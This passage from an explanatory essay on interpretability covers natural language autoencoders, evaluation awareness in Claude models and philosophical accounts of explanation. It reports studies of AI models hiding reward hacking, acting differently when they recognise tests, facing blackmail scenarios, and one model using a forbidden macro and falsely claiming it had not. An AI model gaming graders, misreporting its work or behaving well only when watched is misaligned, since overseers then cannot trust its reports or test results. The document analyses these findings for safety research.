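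A pragmatist could also reply that discovering the problem took no theory of identification, since Kantamneni and colleagues found it by translating the texts and looking at the scores. Joshi and colleagues would answer that someone first has to think of translating them. Under their approach, researchers state in advance which kinds of variation their data contains, and this shows which tests are missing. Before deployment, it is more useful to know that a detector's data included no French than to know only that its English score is high.

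Sparse shift autoencoders build variation into training by learning from pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts, without labels for the concepts that differ. Under stated assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them, just as an ordinary SAE can't separate features that always occur together. The guarantee applies to a real model only if the assumptions hold there, and Joshi and colleagues treat whether they do as an open practical question. A pragmatist would want the method to beat a simple probe before adopting it.

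How much has to be identified depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs very little, because it can still separate two classes when the features are mixed together, provided a weighted sum can undo the mixing. Steering requires the right subspace, but not every direction within it. Editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual features, since changing a mixture would change other things as well. By this reasoning, if two SAEs divided up the same information differently, it would matter little to someone using either to build a classifier, but it would be a serious problem for someone who expected to remove exactly one concept by deleting a single feature.

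## Sentences decoded from activations, and claims that a model knows it is being tested

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few sentences of English, whereas an SAE produces thousands of directions that someone must then label. Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026 and uses them in safety assessments, where they have supported the claim that Claude sometimes believes it is being tested without saying so. That claim is harder to check than one about Texas features, because nobody has an independent record of what a model believes, and it is unclear whether "believes" is the right word.

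### From an activation to a sentence and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) as two adapted copies of the model under study.

1. The verbaliser receives an activation $\mathbf{h}$ in place of one word of a fixed prompt, and writes a short description of it.
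2. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs an activation $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, its best guess at the original.

Training tries to bring $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ close to $\mathbf{h}$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

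$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached about 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give, so the typical distance from the original is still about 55% as large ($\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$).

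Under this objective, nonsense would do just as well as readable text if the reconstructor could decode it. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways. Before the main training, they have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They train both halves of the NLA on these summaries, which alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they penalise the verbaliser for drifting from the style it has learned.

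The wording of the descriptions could still carry information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording. The descriptions also became more informative over the course of training, as measured by five tests with known answers, though some gains were small (from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Opus 4.6). A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that such tasks require an NLA.

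### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

The strongest evidence for the descriptions comes from editing them. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

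The researchers replaced "rabbit" in the description with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on the original and edited descriptions, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results as a steering direction:

$$\mathbf{h} \rightarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

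A stricter test, replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour. The same replacement did consistently make Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "mouse", with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning. So the description of Opus 4.6's activation captured something that influences the rhyme, but the rebuilt activation was not an adequate substitute for the original.

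The edit also put the word "mouse" into the description, so the steering may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. The edit did not include the word "odd", so the model must have used the information about rewards.

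Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA captures the model's "latent belief about the situation". Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker interpretation, in which the steering direction carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the state affects the choice but could represent the instructions. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

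### Useful leads

NLAs have also led researchers to facts they could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

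In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on it, and an attribution graph supported this.

The researchers also tested NLAs in an auditing game, in which an AI auditor had to discover a model's hidden motive. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained in earlier work to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

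This is the kind of proxy task that Nanda's team recommends, and the NLA did better on it than SAEs, but the success rate is still low. The marking scheme also favoured NLAs slightly more than the one in earlier work, because the researchers added a clause giving credit for evidence from inside the model. They say the old scheme undervalued such evidence, which seems reasonable, and they finalised the new one before applying it to all the runs.

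### Invented details

Many of the statements in NLA descriptions are false. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each statement in the descriptions against that text.

Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Removing a true statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training.

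Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes, treating them as hypotheses and confirming them with other methods. They also warn that the verbaliser, as a full language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Their error rates apply only to statements about the input text. A statement that the model is trying to mislead a grader can't be checked against the prompt.

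### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain why a good reconstruction can't settle such questions. They imagine a description with two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the first claim to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation. A high FVE is therefore no evidence that the model is softening bad news.

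This is correct, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they support each of their case studies with another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that other methods are unavailable in the cases where people most want to use NLAs. Researchers can search training data for mistranslated prompts, but when they suspect a commercial model of having a hidden goal, they have no known answer to check against.

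That goes a little too far, because a claim about a hidden goal still predicts behaviour, and researchers can test the prediction. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose a test based on the rabbit experiment. A researcher edits the part of the description that says what the state does. If the reconstruction hardly changes, the score never supported that part. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the edited description predicts. In the imagined example, changing "soften" to "state bluntly" should make the model's replies blunter. Šekrst and Geld would also print the two parts of each description separately and report how many of the checkable statements were false.

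### Starting from false statements

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small public model, shows that the score only weakly constrains the decoded text. The researchers used Anthropic's published code but asked Claude to write false summaries for the initial training. Claude's summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, placed the craft's origins in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers had another Claude model judge, at several points in training, how many of the NLA's statements were true of the input text.

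| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the initial training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True statements after the initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True statements at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This may be because the reconstructor learns what the false statements stand for. If the verbaliser always calls fitness websites "books on exercise", the reconstructor can treat that phrase as a name for fitness websites. Paraphrasing the statements wouldn't reveal this, because the reconstructor would probably treat "a volume about working out" the same way.

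Another possibility is that a few true words account for most of the FVE. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained using only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67.

The experiment was limited to one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used, and its ordinary NLA was also wrong more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. By the Qwen researchers' reading of Anthropic's results, it was right in 64% of its statements about themes, 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, so FVE is a poor guide to which of two NLAs is more truthful.

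Training removed some of the content that came from the initial summaries. When the researchers ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping to identify the particular activation. Training is less likely to remove a false statement that varies with the text, because such a statement can still help to identify the activation.

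### Does Claude recognise tests?

Companies test models in invented scenarios because they can't wait for a model to have a real opportunity to do harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the scenario as a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real one. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it.

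Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's 2025 safety report, describes attempts to suppress internal signs that the model knew it was being tested, both in honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and in longer audit conversations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, some features became active on emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests "influences some of its alignment-relevant behavior, even when not explicitly verbalized".

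This is evidence from intervention, but like the Texas swap, it needs a comparison with random pushes of the same size. Even if the effect were larger than that of random pushes, it would not show what the features represent. They might track suspicious content in general, and suppressing them would then make the model respond less cautiously to real tricks as well as to tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA on Opus 4.6. In a transcript where the model chose not to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, one description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and had a language model grade them. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of an evaluation if any of its 50 descriptions did. The grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers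 on 97% of 186 descriptions.

By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested on 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website. It exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

Because one description out of 50 is enough for a transcript to count as aware, even a small error rate can distort the measure. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of transcripts would count as aware, since $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$. The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are much rarer than this, at least on ordinary text. The measure also misses some awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected less than the model had openly expressed,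 and even descriptions of tokens next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only for comparisons, not as estimates of how strongly the model believes anything.

### A test, or an artificial-looking prompt?

They checked the NLA measure by changing conditions that should make the model more or less likely to think it is being tested. They compared tests with real use, and had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. They also steered the model along a direction obtained by comparing its activations on matched prompts with and without a statement that it was being tested. The measure rose or fell as expected each time, although several of the differences after rewriting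 were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would respond the same way. The table applies this alternative explanation to each result.

| Result | What it supports | Would "this prompt looks artificial" explain it as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing features in Sonnet 4.5 increased misbehaviour in some cases | What the features represent affects behaviour | Yes, and so would general wariness |
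| The Opus 4.6 measure is higher on tests than in real use | Some state distinguishes the two | Yes |
| It falls when prompts are more realistic | The state depends on how the prompt is written | Yes, at least as well |
| It follows steering along a "being tested" direction | The NLA detects a state that statements about testing produce | Less well, but "this text is about testing" would |

The objection is therefore stronger against the first three results than against the last. A prompt can say that a model is being tested without looking artificial, so the steering experiment connects the measure with the idea of testing. But it doesn't show that the same state arises when nobody mentions a test.

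Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness also fit the weaker reading, that the model recognises the type of question without believing it is being tested. One for SWE-bench read "Consistent with swebench task format", and another mentioned "a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions).

To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a model natural-looking prompts with good evidence that they come from a test, and strange-looking prompts with good evidence that they are real. If the state represents a belief about testing, it should follow the evidence rather than the style. Anthropic took a step in this direction by including real conversations flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round Claude's safeguards, which resemble safety tests in content. The measure stayed low in these conversations, which suggests that it doesn't merely detect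 sinister subject matter. But messages from real users may still look less artificial than tests.

The wording of the claims hides this gap. Anthropic's announcement is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and describes NLAs as showing what Claude is thinking. Šekrst and Geld criticise this wording but call the technical paper careful. The paper is more careful about evidence, but its abstract also refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". "Represented the prompt as test-like" would be closer to what the experiments support.

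### Asking the model

A simpler method would be to ask the model whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA because a model answering a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, and because it might not answer honestly. They think the verbaliser is less likely to pick up such clues because it receives only one activation.

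*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies the related question of whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This made them 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked to explain their answers, two of the models mentioned the expert in less than 2% of cases, and the third did so in 6.4%.

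The models might still use the information about the expert when writing explanations, without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence of this inside the models, and counted a result as positive only if it beat a control that lacked the specific information being tested. In one test, copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage changed the model's next-word predictions by 0.194 on the scale used. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed them by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the expert had named.

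The main test looked for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the activations that represented which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh removed this direction, or replaced its value with the one for another option, and measured the effect $\theta$ on the start of the explanation. The same procedure, with the option labels scrambled, produced a control direction with effect $\theta_0$. The ratio

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

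is the share of the effect that a direction without the right information can reproduce. To pass, the original effect had to be distinguishable from zero, the upper end of the 95% interval for $R$ had to be below 0.5, and the control's own effect had to be close to zero.

All three models failed the test, although the directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the relevant variation in their activations. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing or replacing the direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was about one ten-thousandth as large as the effect of changing the expert's choice. Llama-3.2-3B came closest. Its direction had a larger effect than a random one in all three repetitions, which would have counted as a success if random directions had been the only control. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect.

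A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure. Eftekharizadeh doesn't treat this as proof, because the real and control directions changed the activations by different amounts. The design also doesn't separate which option the expert names from whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining, since changing the expert's choice changes both.

The failures don't show that the expert has no effect on the models' explanations. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read, which was layer 2 or 3 in two of the models. The activations there may mostly record which letter appeared in the prompt, and the model might use the expert's choice in another form or at a later layer when it generates the explanation.

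Claims about evaluation awareness also need controls. To show that suppressing a "being tested" direction changes behaviour because of what the direction represents, researchers could repeat the procedure with the "test" and "not a test" labels scrambled. They could also derive an "artificial" direction from pairs of artificial and natural prompts, none of them tests. If suppressing that direction caused as much misbehaviour as suppressing the "being tested" direction, there would be little reason to attribute the effect to a belief about testing.

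### What the findings do in a release assessment

Anthropic has used evidence about evaluation awareness mainly to decide how far to trust its other tests. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* reports that, after Sonnet 4.5, the company acknowledged that it needed to make its test scenarios more realistic. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of a set of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model often wrote that it was being tested, according to the system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic also expected the model to recognise the tests when it didn't say so, because they were variants of the same three stories. Anthropic based this decision on what the model wrote, and inferred the awareness it didn't express.

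The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that awareness of being tested wasn't the main reason for Sonnet 4.5's better safety results. The model also improved on tests that looked just like ordinary use, where it couldn't have known it was being tested. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on interpreting any internal state.

Interpretability had a larger role in later assessments. Anthropic describes using attribution graphs, SAE features and models trained to answer questions about activations as practical tools in the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, NLAs provided a lead about cheating. The instructions for one training task forbade macros (small stored programs), but the model used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. NLA descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader, though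 its written output contained no such reasoning. The statement was clearly false from the script alone, so the NLA added only the suggested motive, which is the hardest part to verify. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, reports that the assessment also examined what happens when researchers suppress the model's unspoken awareness of tests.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic still assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based partly on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing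 and interpretability research.

The system card also includes a measure based on internal evidence. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

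The definition of this measure includes a causal claim, that the model lets its awareness "shape a substantive choice". But a judge can find a plausible connection between an internal state and a choice even if no one has changed the state to see whether the choice changes. The 43% is therefore good evidence that signs of awareness are common and have become more common, if the scoring was consistent across models. It is weaker evidence that awareness changed what the model did in 43% of cases.

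cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This matters more for a release decision than whether "belief" is the right word. If a model behaves better in artificial-looking scenarios, those scenarios make it look safer than it is, whether it believes they are tests or merely responds to their style. The distinction does affect the remedy, since more realistic prompts should solve a problem of style, while a model that reasons about whether it is being tested might find other clues.

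Outsiders can't easily tell how much the internal evidence contributed to the overall rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low, but says that close decisions about Anthropic's risk thresholds still come down to "vibes".

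## Philosophical accounts of when an explanation deserves belief

Whether Claude "believes" it is being tested depends partly on experiments that nobody has run and partly on what an explanation must provide. Philosophers of science have argued about what explanations must provide for most of a century. Some think an explanation has to describe real parts of a system, while others think it only has to predict what the system will do. Researchers who agree about the data can therefore still disagree about whether a feature explains a network's behaviour.

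### Mechanisms and their parts

The philosopher Carl Craver, who works mainly on neuroscience, argues that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts of the mechanism behind it, what they do and how they are organised. He counts something as a working part only if changing it changes what the whole mechanism does, and setting the mechanism to work changes the part.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook apply this account to neural networks. They argue that researchers should study a large network as biologists study an organism, by splitting its behaviour into functions, assigning these to parts, and rebuilding the system from the resulting description. Their main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves. The circuit behind these neurons spans five layers and about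 50,000 parameters, and builds curve detectors from detectors of edges and lines. To check the description, one of the researchers set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and its responses closely resembled those of the trained circuit.

Kästner and Crook regard this as what Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed. Its severity depends on how finely the researchers compared the responses. A hand-built network that adds by the clock method would be as accurate as one that adds by the pizza method, since both are always right, but its pattern of scores would differ.

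In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour in the structures it has learned, and that researchers try to extract it. They call this the Explanatory View, and they call the ideal version of the explanation the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the output is not enough.

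They also set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real things, trace a causal chain without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out wrong. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" gives a causal chain but fails the second condition because the aether doesn't exist. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" fails the third because it leaves out the causal steps.

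The requirement that an explanation refer to real things is the hardest to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real, but they adopt Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to alter the activations so that the network wrongly treats an input as having the property.

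These criteria can be met too easily. In Makelov's tiny network, the activations were $(x, 0, x)$ and the output was $h_3 + 2h_2$. The suspect direction, $(1,1,0)$, combined an activation that nothing reads with one that is always zero. A network's position along this direction rises with $x$, so it carries information about the input. Removing the direction gives

$$(x, 0, x) \rightarrow \left(\tfrac{x}{2}, -\tfrac{x}{2}, x\right), \qquad y = x - x = 0,$$

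so the network seems to use it. And patching along it makes the network output the number from another run. The direction passes all three tests, and it passes Craver's two-way test as well.

A mechanist could accept that the direction is a real part, which it is if the output is described as $x - x + x$. A mechanist who doesn't accept this needs an independent way to decide what counts as a part. Makelov and colleagues rely on the boundaries between attention heads and MLPs, but the architecture sets those boundaries, and mechanists usually want to find the parts that training created.

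### What would have been different

On James Woodward's interventionist account, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), to explain an outcome is to say how it would have changed if something else had been different. One variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, provided the intervention affects the second only through the first. An explanation is better if it holds over a wider range of changes.

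Woodward's account fits interpretability well because researchers can set any activation to any value. On this account, the Texas features help explain why Haiku said "Austin" if swapping them changes the answer as predicted, even if nobody knows how later layers turn a state into its capital. The account also gives a reason to doubt the experiment that suppressed BERT's grammar heads during training: the penalty also changed how much BERT attended to neighbouring words, which could have worsened its grammar by itself.

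However, researchers have to choose variables before they can intervene on them. In the tiny network, one can treat $(1,1,0)$ as a variable and change it while holding the other coordinates fixed. The output changes, so $(1,1,0)$ is a cause by Woodward's definition. Woodward treats the choice of variables as a separate problem. SAE researchers face this problem when two training runs give them different features, because intervening on each set shows its effects but doesn't determine which set to choose.

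Woodward's account is more helpful about extreme interventions. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes pushed features to negative values that no prompt would produce. An interventionist can accept such results if the researchers state the range over which their claim has held, for example "at these strengths, with another US state swapped in".

### Accepting an explanation without believing it

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that accepting a theory only requires believing that it is right about what people can observe, so one can use a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. He also thought of explanations as answers to questions about why one thing happened rather than another, such as why Haiku said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento".

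*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is similarly pragmatic, treating an explanation as a simplified model of a network that should be accepted if it helps people predict and control the network.

Van Fraassen's distinction applies awkwardly to neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists posit to explain what they can see. In a network, researchers can read every activation exactly, but they can't read off which directions to treat as units or what, if anything, those directions mean. A pragmatist can therefore accept that pushing Haiku's activations along a certain direction produces "Sacramento" and remain neutral about whether the direction represents California.

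This position still requires strong evidence. An explanation that is right about everything observable would have to predict both a network's activations and its answers, including on inputs nobody has tried yet. A realist might say that only a true explanation gives us reason to expect such success, because the mechanism it describes will still be there when the inputs change. Van Fraassen could reply that this expectation is only as good as the evidence for the mechanism, which is the same set of successful predictions.

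### Weighing the virtues

Philosophers who find all these accounts too narrow often judge explanations by a list of good qualities, or virtues. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compile such a list for interpretability from four traditions in the philosophy of science, and argue that each virtue makes an explanation more likely to be true. The table gives the main virtues and, for each, an earlier case that lacks it.

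| Virtue | What it requires | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fitting the data used to find the explanation | The clock formula, applied to a pizza network |
| Fruitfulness | Predicting data found later | The "living room" feature, tested in French |
| Simplicity | Assuming or describing as little as possible | Separate features for every colour and shape combined |
| Unification | Explaining several things with the same parts | A circuit for one type of sentence |
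| Being hard to vary | Getting worse if someone changes a detail | Decoded sentences whose false details could be swapped |
| Lawfulness | Appealing to general principles about networks | Most accounts of single circuits |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define many of these mathematically. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if small changes to it cannot improve

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. The formula also shows how accuracy and simplicity can conflict. Suppose explanation A takes 100 bits to state and leaves 50 bits of detail in the data unexplained, while B takes 130 bits and leaves 10. B is better, with a total of 140 against 150. With half as much data, the unexplained detail would fall to 25 and 5 bits, and A would be better, with 125 against 135. The explanations haven't changed, only the amount of data.

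Different measures of simplicity can also favour different explanations. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, combined features such as "blue square" keep one feature active instead of two, but require a dictionary of nine features instead of six. If all the combinations are equally common, identifying one takes about 3.2 bits under either scheme ($\log_2 9 = 2\log_2 3$). The combined features are therefore simpler if we count active features, but separate colour and shape features are simpler if we measure the whole description, including the dictionary. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, switching to description length helps SAEs avoid unwanted feature splitting.

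An explanation can be better than its rival on more than one virtue and still be wrong. The simpler of Wang and colleagues' two circuits for identifying indirect objects was also the more accurate, although it left out attention heads that matter.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the two accounts of how networks multiply permutations, which they describe as mutually inconsistent, to show why the field needs their framework. But later work, co-authored by Jaburi, found that each account described part of the same mechanism. Scoring the two against each other would have favoured one of them, although a third account was better. Researchers can use a list of virtues to rank the explanations people have thought of, but the best of them may still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate compact proofs highly, a method that Jaburi has helped to develop, though their reasons don't depend on that.

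### Claims that could turn out wrong

Falsifiability is both one of the four conditions and one of the virtues. Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised interpretability researchers for relying too much on intuition and attractive pictures. They illustrated a falsifiable approach by improving one hypothesis in stages.

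1. Very weak: neurons that respond selectively to a feature are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody can test this without knowing what "foundation" means.
2. Weak: if selectivity is important, such neurons should exist. They might exist anyway.
3. Average: if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy.
4. Strong: removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If networks rely more on directions spread across many neurons, removing those directions should do more damage.

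The last version is better because it makes a specific prediction and includes a rival. By this standard, "the model uses the Texas features" is about average, while "replacing them with the California features will produce 'Sacramento'" is strong.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims should be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. They think many current causal claims do not meet these standards because intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as intervening on another feature.

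A researcher can also protect a claim from a failed test by blaming the test. Wang and colleagues had good grounds for doing so when they attributed the small effect of removing GPT-2's name mover heads to backup heads, because they identified the backup heads and measured what those heads did. Without such evidence, a researcher could defend a claim about any component by saying that something else compensated. Researchers can guard against this by stating before the experiment which result would count against the claim.

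Falsifiability is a reason to test a claim, but not to believe it. For example, the claim that BERT needs no attention heads is falsifiable but false. Popper denied that surviving tests makes a theory probable, so his account is little help to someone who is deciding whether to rely on a feature and needs to know how much a passed test should raise their confidence.

### Must a good explanation be unique?

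Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has a single ur-explanation, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea of a "One True Decomposition" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these is the real level. A neuron's firing is a simple event in an account of a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism involving ion channels. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists need different models for different purposes. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

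Pluralism is a good reply to people who worry about every case of feature splitting. A feature for base64 text and three features for its letters, digits and encoded words can both be right, just as "bird" and "sparrow" can. But two SAEs of the same size that learn different features from the same data don't obviously describe the network at different levels, and neither do the clock and pizza accounts of how networks do modular addition. Pluralism allows several explanations to be true together, but it doesn't make them compatible when they predict different things.

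Researchers can settle a disagreement between explanations by finding an input or an intervention on which the explanations' predictions differ. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. It might detect doctors, which would suggest a bias, or it might detect men, which would not. Sentences like those in training can't distinguish these explanations, but a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could.

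Sometimes no test can decide between two explanations. The two descriptions of Makelov's tiny network are the same function written in different coordinates, so they imply the same result for every possible change to its activations. A realist can still insist that one is correct, but only by appealing to something else, such as simplicity. Most cases are less extreme. For example, the many circuits that fit the XOR networks can differ in what they imply about removing a neuron.

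Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument for uniqueness is also inconclusive. They infer from the success of networks and of explanations that the explanations are approximately true, then add that the ur-explanation is unique. But two different explanations can both be approximately true. A researcher needs only that the remaining explanations agree about whatever the researcher plans to do, which is a weaker requirement than uniqueness.

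### Does usefulness give a reason to believe?

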